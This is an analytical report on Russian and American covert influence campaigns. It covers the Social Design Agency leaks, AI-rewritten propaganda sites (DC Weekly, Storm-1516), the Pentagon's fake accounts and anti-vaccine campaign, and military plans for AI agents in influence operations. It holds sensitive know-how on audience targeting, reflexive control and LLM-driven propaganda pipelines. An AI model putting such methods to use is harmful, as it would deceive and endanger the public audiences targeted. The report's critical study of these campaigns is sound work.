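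The evidence for this sequence is thin, although most of it is technically plausible, since Russian forces can locate phones and have plenty of artillery. Collins gives no date, place or unit in the passage, and Business Insider was quoting him when it reported the tactic. Associated Press did not report a strike timed to any of the messages it collected. Kirienko's text arrived while shells were already falling, and in a bombardment almost any message will be followed by an explosion, so soldiers could see a connection where there was none. The texts to families are the hardest part to explain. A simulator that covers a few kilometres of front cannot reach a mother in another region, so the sender would need to know her number and whose mother she was. Captured phones or stolen records could supply both, but nobody has shown that they did. It is safest to treat the sequence as a credible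 officer's account of something that may have happened, not as an established routine.

The effect on morale is also uncertain. Roman Chashurin, a tank gunner at Debaltseve, said his unit joked about the texts. Svetlana Andreychuk, a volunteer who took supplies to the front, thought the texts did affect some people, because they came regularly and the soldiers were exhausted.

### Reflexive control

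If the artillery sequence happened as Collins described it, it is a good example of reflexive control, the Soviet and Russian idea of giving an opponent information that leads him to make a decision you want. The Soviet mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed the idea in the 1960s. He analysed a conflict by what each side believes, including what it believes about the other side's beliefs. If the real situation is *T*, a commander, X, acts on his own picture of it, *Tx*, and his opponent, Y, has a picture of X's picture, *Txy*. Y uses *Txy* to work out what change in *Tx* would make X choose the action Y wants, then supplies information to produce that change. X still makes the decision by his own goals and habits of reasoning.

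The method therefore works even if nobody changes his mind about the war. The soldier in Collins's account can recognise every text he receives as an enemy trick, but his family cannot tell whether he is alive, so they call or text him in fear. The gunners need only the signal from his phone. The Allies used the same logic in Operation Fortitude when they gave German commanders a reason to keep their divisions near Calais.

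Reflexive control depends on an accurate *Txy*. If Y misjudges what X fears or values, the information may push X the wrong way, and if X sees through the scheme, he can pretend to be fooled and trap Y. The idea is also easy to abuse as an explanation, because an analyst can always claim that Moscow induced a Western government's decision that suits it. To support that claim, the analyst would need evidence that Russian planners sought the decision and that the government would otherwise have decided differently. Carnegie Endowment (2023) warns against exaggerating Russia's power in this field and argues that the Kremlin's information war is primarily about the security of the regime at home.

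### Acts staged for the news

In Europe, organisers linked to Russia have paid people to commit small, shocking acts that newspapers are bound to report. In May 2024, three Bulgarians spray-painted red hands on the Shoah Memorial, the Holocaust memorial in Paris. Mediapart reports that a French court later sentenced a fourth Bulgarian, Nikolay Ivanov, to four years in prison for paying for their travel and accommodation.

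In September 2025 a group left severed pig heads, each marked "Macron" in blue ink, outside nine mosques and Muslim cultural centres in and around Paris. A court in Serbia convicted three Serbian men, finding that Russian intelligence structures had directed them in order to incite unrest and intolerance. The same group had poured green paint on synagogues and the Holocaust museum in Paris. According to Mediapart, the cell's organiser handled the logistics without setting foot in France, and the similarity between his role and Ivanov's helped convince French domestic intelligence that Russia was behind the attacks.

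Internal Russian files about the pig heads have since leaked. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a report on the operation. According to that report, six operatives arrived on 7 September, scouted the sites on the 8th, delivered the heads that night and left the country. It includes previously unpublished photographs of the heads before the attack. A contractor exaggerating its role could not have taken these from the press, so whoever compiled the report had material from the people who carried out the attack. Khodorkovsky, the exiled Russian opposition figure who published a translation, notes that the organisers timed the attack to a wave of protests planned for 10 September, though he gives the number of sites as ten and other reports give nine.

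These acts need little audience analysis. The organisers chose groups that already had reason to feel threatened, and relied on the press to tell everyone else. The report on the pig heads ends with a long list of articles in French, English and Russian. Online accounts can add to the coverage. In November 2023 the French foreign ministry accused a Russian network of using automated accounts to spread photographs of Stars of David stencilled on buildings in Paris. But the pig heads made the international news without such help, and an operation that starts with international coverage can skip most of the Breakout Scale.

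One plan in the leaked files, apparently never carried out, went further by having recruits desecrate a statue of Charles de Gaulle in the name of Ukrainian nationalists. The planners expected the police to catch the recruits, so they required them to believe they were working for a Ukrainian charity. Their honest confessions would then have misled investigators.

The worshippers who found the heads were frightened, but neither the verdicts nor the leaked files show whether hostility between communities grew. James Pamment, who studies foreign interference at Lund University in Sweden, told Laine and colleagues that the documents indicated "a pattern of reckless escalation".

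### How the Social Design Agency studied its audiences

The leaked files point to the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm that specialises in election campaigns. The EU sanctioned the SDA in July 2023 and the United States followed in March 2024, both citing its part in Doppelganger, a campaign that since 2022 has published pro-Russian articles on imitations of the websites of outlets such as Fox News and *The Washington Post*. Reporters obtained several thousand of the firm's files in 2024 and several dozen more in 2026, though many of the 2026 files have no clear author and some may come from Vladimir Putin's presidential administration. The FBI also obtained SDA records, which an agent described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024). According to the affidavit, Sergei Kiriyenko, Putin's first deputy chief of staff, directed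 and controlled Doppelganger.

An SDA manual for a campaign aimed at Ukrainians divides the work into monitoring, analytics, content production and content delivery. For monitoring, staff kept a list of more than 2,800 influential people in 81 countries, including politicians, journalists and comedians. A second list named over 1,900 "anti-influencers", who apparently posted material that the firm considered contrary to Russian aims. About a fifth of the first list and a quarter of the second were in the United States. The firm also followed opinion polls and the press. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre that reviewed part of the leak, found that a typical daily summary for Germany contained about 20 articles on subjects such as economic worries and protests against arms deliveries.

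Staff fed what they collected into dashboards that tracked public opinion. In a project for the 2024 US election, they proposed separate messages for six swing states and targeted advertisements that would let them watch responses in real time. Commenters and automated accounts would then join the discussion, and the planners would base later advertisements on which group had reacted most strongly. Like the teams in the Cyber Fortress exercise, they were looking for reactions rather than changes of mind.

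The SDA's paper on Latvia shows that its analysis could be good but sometimes did little to help its campaigns. Re:Baltica's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty* reports that the analysts acknowledged that young Russian speakers in Latvia were integrating into Europe, that the community had reacted "too negatively" to the invasion, and that only the poor, the uneducated and opponents of vaccination still supported the idea of a pro-Russian uprising. They also considered the economy fairly strong. The planners nevertheless proposed a campaign called "We are refugees too", in which Russian speakers would claim they had become refugees when the Soviet Union collapsed and demand the same benefits as Ukrainians. Re:Baltica's fact-checkers saw no sign that such messages became popular. The execution was also poor, since accounts with English names posted comments in Latvian under news stories.

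Other instructions suggest that audiences were often segmented only by country. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) quotes an order for a comment written as a 38-year-old German woman who wants cheap Russian energy. Commenters for the United States and Poland were also to write as 38-year-old women, complaining about military aid and food prices respectively. These grievances are plausible, but the instructions give no reason for choosing a woman of that age and don't specify whom she was meant to convince.

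### Why analysts doubt the agency's figures

The SDA set numerical targets for its campaigns. In Germany it wanted the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) to reach 20% in the polls, and 55% of the public to be unwilling to sacrifice their prosperity for a victory over Russia. In France it wanted 20% for the far-right National Rally and more than 44% of the public to be unwilling to make that sacrifice. Polls are closer to a measure of effectiveness than a count of posts is, but they are also affected by inflation, immigration and the conduct of governments, and the SDA had no comparable population that was not exposed to its campaign. The target for the National Rally was also modest, since its candidate, Marine Le Pen, won 23% in the first round of the presidential election in April 2022. After far-right parties gained seats in the European elections of 2024, the firm declared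 "a serious success of the campaign in social networks", although its analysts admitted that some of those parties might support Ukraine.

SDA's figures for reach are worse. CeMAS found a table of 11,009 comments that SDA staff had left on Facebook, Instagram and Telegram between 15 May and 2 August 2022, with a claimed reach of over 165 million views. Staff had estimated the views by adding up the followers of the pages where the comments appeared and assuming that one follower in a hundred would see them. This implies a total of 16.5 billion followers, about twice the world's population, so the same people must have been counted many times. It also implies about 15,000 views per comment. By contrast, CeMAS identified 104 German posts in the style of the campaign on X in August 2024 that averaged 6,886 views by the platform's own count, even though these were full posts rather than comments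 under someone else's.

The firm also claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. Its records list eight commentators and one bot-farm operator, so software must have posted nearly all the comments, if they existed. Few people may read comments posted in such numbers. An early assessment in the National Security Archive found that most of Doppelganger's engagement on Facebook came from fake likes the campaign had bought, and that users responded to its pages with jokes about the authors' bonuses in roubles.

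Clicks on advertisements are better evidence, because somebody had to respond. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined 480 leaked screenshots of the SDA's Facebook advertising accounts with more than 8,000 advertisements that investigators had already detected. It estimated that the advertisements drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU after the July 2023 sanctions and earned Meta, Facebook's owner, at least $338,000, or about $2.75 a click. The campaign reached people, but on a far smaller scale than it reported, and a click does not show that the reader believed the article.

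The SDA had every reason to exaggerate its impact, because its client funded it. Staff compiled 15 publications about Doppelganger by governments, companies and newspapers, and presented them as proof that the West was "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study of more than 3,000 of the documents, concludes that the campaign's impact has been overestimated and that the SDA used Western countermeasures to strengthen its own position. If investigators stay silent, readers may take the fake articles for real ones, but if they describe a weak campaign as a grave threat, they help its managers win the next contract. Reports that included realistic estimates of the campaign's reach would be less useful to the SDA.

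### A propaganda site before and after AI

CeMAS found references to ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney in the SDA's files, but these references do not show what difference the tools made. Another Russian operation, DC Weekly, can be studied more closely. It posed as an American news site, with invented journalists and a steady supply of articles. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected an almost complete record of its posts before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November of that year.

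Until 20 September, the site copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles from other outlets, now mostly Fox News and Russian state media. One article carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other stray notes showed instructions to favour Donald Trump and the Republicans and to be cynical about NATO. Because the change was abrupt, the researchers could compare the site before and after it.

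After the switch to AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues sensibly used the busier period before the drop as their baseline, since a comparison with the lull would have made AI's effect look larger. However, they studied only one site, and they acknowledge that its operators may have added money or staff at the same time. Leaked notes show that the operators also used AI to score candidate articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

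The researchers also argue that AI broadened the site's coverage. They fitted a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of topic *i* in the article. An article on one topic has an entropy of zero, while one split evenly between two topics scores about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, or by about 55%. But this is an average of the variety within each article. A site that published 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero despite its wide coverage. The change of sources is more convincing evidence, since the operators could now take a neutral report, or a Russian one, and have it rewritten with the slant they wanted. The subjects changed as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29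 in June to 0.69 in October, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained sizeable after the researchers allowed for coverage of Ukraine and of the war in Israel and Gaza that began in October.

In a survey experiment, Wack and colleagues compared how people responded to articles from before and after the switch. The later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones, and people did not find the site less credible. The operators therefore produced more without a visible loss of quality, which matters if they had previously faced a trade-off between the two. They did not necessarily persuade 2.4 times as many people, because the survey participants were given the articles, while other readers had to find DC Weekly first. The study also did not count how many of the site's readers changed their minds.

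Most of the articles probably served to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that a few invented stories could pass as journalism. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one invented story that President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted. AI made the filler articles easier to produce, but it may have contributed little to the false stories that spread most widely.

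### The instructions behind Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian operation that spreads invented or distorted news, largely through CopyCop, a network of imitation news sites. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 of the operation's French articles from 84 sites with 2,385 articles by human journalists from 12 sources linked to the newspaper group Ouest-France. Both sets date from December 2024 to December 2025.

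| Measure | Human press | Storm-1516 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences containing quotations | 32% | 11% |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | 10% |

The best evidence of how the operators worked is text they carelessly left in the articles. On 50 of the 84 sites, Icard and colleagues found traces of instructions to a language model or of its replies. They counted 238 affected articles, about 9% of the total, but they used another language model to find them and did not check its accuracy against human readers. In one article the operators published the model's entire checklist, according to which it had rewritten the source in French, removed the names of other media, condemned President Emmanuel Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, and praised Putin. One instruction was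 to dwell on France's economic problems if the source mentioned them. The source did not mention them, as the model's output acknowledged, but the model added some economic criticism anyway.

The checklist fits the measurements well, since an order to remove other media should reduce quotations and orders to condemn people should make articles more subjective. But the checklist comes from a single article, and the two sets also differ in authorship, purpose and number of outlets, so the instructions cannot explain every difference. The ten points specify whom to attack and whom to praise, but no age group, region, occupation or fear to appeal to. The only audience they define is people who read French. Many warnings about AI propaganda concern messages tailored to each reader, whereas this checklist describes one message for everybody, attached to whatever was in the news.

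Icard and colleagues also tried to identify the model. The security company Recorded Future's research team, Insikt Group, had named Meta's Llama 3 family, whose weights anyone can download and run without supervision. The test rests on the observation that a language model asked to rewrite a text usually changes less if a model wrote it in the first place. For each original and its rewrite, the researchers calculated

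similarity = 1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the longer text),

so a 1,000-character article that needed 300 edits would score 0.7. All three suspected Llama models changed the propaganda less than the human journalism, as predicted. But two models from the French Mistral family, which nobody had suspected, did the same, and the difference was largest for one of them. The result is consistent with Llama without singling it out. If the operators did run such a model on their own machines, no AI company could have seen their requests or closed their account.

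### Campaigns reported in 2026

When American military aid to Ukraine fell by 99% in 2025 and European governments took over much of the cost, Storm-1516 shifted its focus to their voters. In *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, Vlahčević Lisinski (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted 34 false claims aimed at France and Germany since January 2025, with 274 million views in total. Their core message was that Ukraine was bankrupting Europe and dragging it towards war. The average of 8 million views per claim suggests that some spread widely, but view counts do not measure belief. Researchers who studied Russia's 2016 campaign against American voters found no detectable change in the voters' attitudes.

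The 2026 leak also includes a claim that a false story about Zelensky buying his mother a flat in Dubai's tallest building received 86 million views. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* uses the leaked documents to connect the story to the SDA. According to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, the files suggest that Storm-1516 coordinated with the Russian presidential administration. If so, the SDA and Storm-1516 would be less clearly separate than their names imply, though the documents do not establish who gave which orders.

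The SDA plans to use AI in 2026 both to analyse audiences and to produce content. Laine and colleagues report a project for France that would make hundreds of videos for six social networks, and a "self-filling knowledge base" on Germany that already held more than 200,000 pages. Another project would monitor nearly 10,000 opinion leaders, roughly twice as many as were on the two lists the FBI described, and a separate tracker would follow the 100 most prominent figures in the French opposition. Prominent people are easier to study than voters because they state their views in public. The SDA can also easily claim success when a politician repeats a Russian argument, even if he believed it before the SDA began monitoring him.

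## The Pentagon's covert online campaigns and its plans for AI

The United States has also used invented news outlets and fake social media accounts. In July and August 2022 Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia while posing as local people and independent media. Two years later Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake accounts during the Covid pandemic to turn people in the Philippines and elsewhere against Chinese vaccines. US Special Operations Command now wants AI agents, which are language models that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to do influence work on a larger scale. The two exposed campaigns are the best public evidence of the work it would expand.

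### The networks removed in 2022

Twitter and Meta gave much of their data to Graphika, a company that maps social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. The resulting report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), covers 299,566 tweets from 146 Twitter accounts, along with 39 Facebook profiles, 16 Facebook pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. The researchers set aside some of the Twitter accounts because they belonged to an open US government messaging programme. They sorted the covert accounts into four groups by audience (Afghanistan, Iran, Central Asia and the Arabic-speaking Middle East) and concluded that the accounts came from several campaigns over almost five years.

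The Central Asian campaign ran ten sham media outlets. Their staff copied articles from the BBC's Russian service and the independent site Meduza, and translated press releases from US embassies so literally that the Russian sounded foreign. One invented journalist's photograph was a doctored picture of a Puerto Rican actor, and other accounts in the networks used AI-generated faces. Several groups of accounts posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, a clear sign of automation. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory noted that these tactics closely resembled those of earlier operations by other countries.

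The operators seem to have paid little attention to which platforms their audiences used. They opened a dozen Twitter accounts for Central Asia, where few people use Twitter, and wrote almost entirely in Russian. They did find an audience in Iran, but its politics were mixed. The researchers took the 60,798 active accounts that followed at least one covert Twitter account, kept the 13,946 with the densest connections to one another, and divided these into communities. Communities that strongly supported the Iranian government contained 2,429 accounts, and those that strongly opposed it contained 2,415. Some of the covert accounts had posed as Iranian hardliners, so the operators may have wanted to reach the government's supporters.

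Few people responded. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the Central Asian Facebook pages had probably bought some of theirs. Two of the Central Asian campaign's videos did reach hundreds of thousands of views. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols. The other showed an Uzbek farmer growing apricots and watermelons in the desert, and did not advance the campaign's argument. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data declared a connection to the US military. Those accounts may have had more time or official help to build a following, but the comparison does not support the idea that Americans must hide their identity to attract an audience.

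The covert accounts also promoted online petitions, including two that called on Kazakhstan to ban Russian television channels. Four articles by Radio Liberty's Kazakh service linked to one of the petitions. These links could raise the campaign's rating on the Breakout Scale, but the US government funds Radio Liberty, so part of the apparent spread may have been one American-funded effort amplifying another.

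In August 2022 neither company publicly named an organisation behind the accounts. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), published that November, linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military" and noted that it posted mainly during American office hours. Meta also described the Russian campaign now known as Doppelganger, so the two can be roughly compared.

| On Meta's platforms | US-linked network | Russian network |
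|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 39 | 1,633 |
| Facebook pages | 16 | 703 |
| Instagram accounts | 26 | 29 |
| Accounts following the pages | about 22,000 | about 4,000 |
| Accounts following on Instagram | about 12,000 | about 1,500 |
| Spending on advertisements | about $2,500 | about $105,000 |

The American network gathered more followers than the Russian one, with far fewer accounts and very little advertising. However, it had existed for years, while the Russian network had begun in May 2022 and lost most of its accounts to Meta's automated filters before investigators looked at it. The American network's follower count is also weak evidence of influence, since most of its posts got little or no response from real users.

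### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) draws on interviews with more than two dozen officials, contractors and researchers. The campaign began in the spring of 2020. Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier brought the virus to Wuhan, and China was promising masks and vaccines to poorer countries. In July President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines asked China for early access to its vaccine and said in the same speech that he would not challenge Beijing in the South China Sea. General Jonathan Braga, who commanded US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed Washington to respond. The aim was to reduce China's influence. A senior officer told Reuters that the planners were thinking about "how we could drag China through the mud", not about public health.

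Soldiers and contractors at the military's psychological operations centre in Tampa, Florida, ran the campaign. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions, nearly all created in the summer of 2020. They posed as Filipinos, used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus", and disparaged Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, ran its own version aimed at Muslims. Its accounts suggested that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and were therefore forbidden. Sinovac denied using any pork product, and many Islamic authorities held that a vaccine containing pork gelatin would be permissible anyway. X used IP addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to Central Command and its contractors.

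These messages suited their audiences much better than the sham news sites had. Many Filipinos already distrusted China, and a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 had left them wary of vaccination. The problem was that the posts discouraged vaccination, when the planners' objective was to make people think less of China.

At least six senior State Department officials responsible for the region objected early, arguing that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. One recalled warning that relations with Manila were already "hanging from a thread". The Pentagon overrode them. In the summer of 2020 Facebook executives told the military that their staff had easily identified its fake accounts. The military replied that many of these served counterterrorism, asked the company to leave them up, and promised to stop the Covid propaganda. The propaganda continued into 2021,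 and Facebook took the matter to President Joe Biden's National Security Council, which ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages by that spring. Reuters found that some ran through April and that other deceptive posts about Covid lasted into the summer.

Nobody knows how many people the campaign dissuaded from getting vaccinated. When Duterte threatened in June 2021 to jail people who refused vaccination, only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million. The dengue scare and existing suspicion of China would have discouraged people even without the campaign, and vaccines were scarce, partly because the United States had bought so many. The fake accounts together had only tens of thousands of followers, and Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts. Esperanza Cabral, a former Philippine health secretary, was sure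 that many people had died of Covid unnecessarily. That is very likely true, but it does not show how many of those deaths the posts caused.

Still, the lack of a measured effect is a poor defence for the people who ran the campaign, because success would have meant harming bystanders. Doubts about one vaccine also tend to spread to others. Public health experts cited Pakistan to Reuters, where the CIA had used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. When the ruse became public, people turned against an unrelated polio campaign and attacked health workers.

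The Pentagon has only partly acknowledged the campaign. Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes a document dated 25 June 2024 that recounts what the Pentagon told Manila. The Pentagon admitted questioning Sinovac's safety and efficacy before Philippine audiences, called the effort "misaligned with our priorities", and said it had stopped in August 2021. Its spokesman then said that the military was not responsible for the posts Reuters had quoted, and declined to say whether contractors were. If contractors wrote them, the admission and the denial could both be accurate, but the denial would mean very little. At a Senate committee hearing in Manila, the chair, Imee Marcos, asked whether the campaign had broken international law.

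The Pentagon's own audit found that commanders had too little control over their contractors. It also criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. Hiding the accounts' origins better would make the next campaign harder to expose but no safer for the public. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

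### Who may authorise a campaign

Covert action, such as a secret CIA effort to influence politics abroad, requires a written finding by the president and reports to the intelligence committees of Congress. "Traditional military activities" are exempt. That exemption plainly covers leaflets dropped on an enemy army, but lawyers could argue about whether it covered fake accounts in a friendly country at peace.

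Congress settled the argument in December 2019 with section 1631 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020 (printed in the U.S. Code under *Principal Information Operations Advisor*). It affirmed that the defence secretary may conduct operations in the "information environment", including clandestine ones, to defend the United States, its allies and its interests, even where there is no fighting. It also classed the clandestine operations as traditional military activities. Congress specified that it was neither expanding nor limiting the secretary's authority, so the main practical effect was to keep these clandestine campaigns outside the covert-action rules.

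In *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, Chesney (2019) welcomed the attempt to build a legal framework but found the list of purposes very broad, because Congress did not define how serious a threat to American "interests" had to be. Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, also objected to the word "clandestine", which normally describes operations that nobody is supposed to notice. Congress was also applying it to operations that people would notice but could not trace to Washington, such as those using fake accounts, which only work if people read them.

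The president or the defence secretary must authorise a clandestine operation. Combatant commanders, the four-star officers in charge of regions such as the Pacific, approve plans for psychological operations. In peacetime they used to need the US embassy's agreement too. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department in campaigns against China and Russia, which is how the Pentagon could override the diplomats a year later. A senior defence official told Reuters that the department has since rescinded parts of the order. Commanders must now work closely with diplomats in the country concerned, and the department restricts messages aimed at whole populations. Because these are internal rules, a later secretary could change them in secret, as Esper did.

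Since section 1631 took effect, the defense secretary has had to brief Congress's armed services and appropriations committees every quarter on significant operations, including all clandestine ones. Chesney thought it "probably a mistake" to leave out the faster reporting that Congress required for sensitive cyber operations. Congress added faster reporting for psychological operations in December 2022, four months after *Unheard Voice* appeared. Section 398 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary to notify the committees within 48 hours after a new psychological operations plan begins or an existing one changes in scope, and to describe its objectives, audience, methods, cost and desired outcome. An annual report must list every plan.

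Neither the notice nor the annual report has to state whether the desired outcome occurred. Congress separately told the secretary to designate a body to measure the impact of information operations, independent of the units that run them. In the month it added the 48-hour rule, Congress also ordered an inventory of the parts of the department that conduct influence operations online, which suggests that it did not have a full list. The quarterly briefings were already compulsory when the vaccine campaign began, but a social media company had to complain to the White House before the campaign was ordered to stop.

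The rules on American audiences are stricter. Section 398 bars the Pentagon from spending money on clandestine psychological operations designed to influence US politics, policies, media or the opinions of US persons. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes* also bars Defense Department spending on propaganda within the United States. Protect Democracy's *Propaganda Rider Two Pager* (2026) describes a similar ban that covers all agencies and extends to private contractors. Congress has renewed that ban in spending laws since 1951, according to the paper.

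The word "designed" in section 398 makes the military's intent the test. A post written for people in Manila can appear on a phone in California without breaking the law, as long as the military did not mean to influence the phone's user. Congress's only safeguard against such spillover was to require the Pentagon to manage the risk. Reuters found no evidence that the vaccine campaign targeted Americans.

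### What the military has requested, bought and used

*Pentagon Document* (Biddle, August 2025) describes a list of technologies that Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list included cameras, sensors, directed-energy weapons and a system of AI agents "with specialized roles to increase the scale of influence operations". In such a system, one model might collect posts, another draft replies and a third check the drafts. The command wanted to influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments", which could mean anything from rebutting critics to drowning them out.

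The command justified the request by saying that online debate moves too fast for its personnel to keep up. Its spokesman, Dan Lessard, told Biddle that the Pentagon's rules require human oversight and decision-making for all such systems, and that its online operations do not target the American public. The need for speed seems hard to fully reconcile with the assurance of human oversight. If a person must approve every message, the system can go no faster than that person reads. It could respond in real time if a person approved only the general plan, but then no one would check the individual messages before they reached readers.

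DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has worked on defending against influence campaigns. Its Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS) programme set out to develop tools that help analysts detect foreign campaigns and segment the audiences that respond to them, both by demographics and by psychographic traits such as worldviews and moral values. The same segmentation could guide an American campaign, because knowing who responds to a Chinese message gives an analyst some idea of who might respond to an American one. But DARPA funds research, so the programme's existence does not show that any unit has used its tools in this way.

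The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO En Bloc 1*, a package of proposed amendments from June 2026, includes one by Representative Abraham Hamadeh on "hyper-local data on population sentiment, influence networks, and adversary narratives". It describes existing tools as slow and too coarse, and would have Special Operations Command brief the committee by 15 January 2027 on AI platforms that map populations and forecast their behaviour. The platforms would combine social media and other open sources with representative surveys and ethnographic research, which is a sounder basis than posts alone. The briefing is supposed to address, among other questions, whether this approach can forecast behaviour.

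Another amendment in the package, by Joe Wilson, would have the Pentagon study whether combatant commanders could delegate approval of tactical information operations to colonels and navy captains. Wilson argues that a message can become outdated while it waits for approval from a four-star officer who also has a war plan to run. Colonels already approve other tactical actions within limits set by their superiors, which is a reasonable precedent. But a local message can have consequences far outside a colonel's area, as the vaccine posts might have, and colonels are less likely than their superiors to hear an ambassador's objections. If AI also multiplied the number of messages, each would get less scrutiny, and from a more junior officer.

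There is much less evidence of purchases. Reuters described the General Dynamics IT contract as one for influence services and did not mention AI. According to *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026), an October report in DefenseScoop, Special Operations Command has an agreement with Smack Technologies for a prototype to improve "joint military campaigning". In American military usage, campaigning covers linked operations of every sort, from exercises to raids. The agreement therefore shows that the command is buying AI for planning, but doesn't establish that it has bought any for propaganda.

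The clearest use of AI in the exposed campaigns was to generate faces for some of the accounts removed in 2022. None of the documents above shows AI agents running an American influence campaign. Since the military keeps such campaigns secret, it might have better tools in service than the public record suggests, but a list of tools it wants is not evidence that it has them.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, restored the name "psychological operations" in a memorandum of 2 December, *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (Department of War, 2025). The Pentagon had dropped the name in 2010 because of its bad connotations. Hegseth wanted the change complete by the end of fiscal 2026 and connected it to reviving "the warrior ethos". The two terms have the same legal meaning, so the memorandum gave nobody new powers. The army is also retraining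 its psychological operations specialists. Wasickanin (2026), in *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare*, reports that a first class of 44 graduated on 2 April.

### The dispute over AI-guided targeting

Erol Yayboke, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, wants the United States to go on the offensive with AI. In *Channeling Augustus*, he argues that commentators have focused on AI's ability to write propaganda and neglected the choice of whom to address and when. He proposes that AI agents first find the sources that matter in a country's online debate and that humans check the list. Other agents would then collect and sort what those sources publish, alert commanders to sudden shifts in opinion, and suggest when and where to send a message, which they could also write. Yayboke is chief operating officer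 of FilterLabs.AI, a company that does this kind of work, so he has both expertise and a commercial interest in the idea.

The emphasis on targeting makes some sense because the operators of the 2022 networks wrote a great deal and reached few people. If the average tweet gets half a like, posting ten times as many of the same kind will mostly produce more tweets that nobody reads. Better writing might not help much either. Biddle cites a 2024 study in *PNAS Nexus* in which language models already wrote propaganda nearly as persuasive as real foreign examples, and models have improved greatly since. Finding people who will pay attention could well be harder than writing persuasively. Yet *Channeling Augustus* reports no trial in which AI-guided timing or targeting changed what an audience did.

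Yayboke says the United States should not use these tools at home, its messages should never encourage or excuse harm to civilians, and humans should have several points of control. He also suggests that AI could simulate thousands of outcomes in advance to reveal risks to bystanders. Simulations might alert planners to a danger they had overlooked, but the planners of the vaccine campaign already knew of the danger because diplomats had told them.

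The rule against civilian harm would probably have ruled out the vaccine posts if somebody had applied it. Human control alone would not have stopped them, because people chose the audience and the message in 2020 and kept going after diplomats and Facebook had objected. They did not have to obey anyone whose job was to consider the effect on Filipinos. A check by an ambassador or a public health official with the power to stop a campaign is therefore much more useful than one by the officer who wants it to succeed.

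Uren (2022), in *The Case Against Covert Western Propaganda*, argues that liberal democracies should not run covert campaigns on social media, and Scientific American's *The Pentagon’s Antivaccine Propaganda Endangered Public Health and Tarnished U.S. Credibility* makes the same case based on the vaccine campaign. Supporters can answer that China and Russia will not stop their own campaigns, and that truthful official statements may never reach people behind a censor's firewall. This answer has some force for Iran or China, where the government blocks foreign media, but little for the Philippines, where American officials could have questioned the Chinese vaccine under their own names and let people judge the evidence.

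Better targeting would not necessarily tell commanders whether a campaign was worth that cost. In an issue brief on information warfare, Atlantic Council (2026) criticises the US military for still judging its efforts to deter rivals by its own activity, such as the number of exercises it holds. It adds that military press officers can count views and likes but seldom know whose they are. It recommends using more AI, which it considers ready to track shifts in perception almost in real time. Such tools could detect a change in what people post, but without a comparison group commanders could not attribute the change to their message.

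## GoLaxy, a Chinese company's system for profiling audiences

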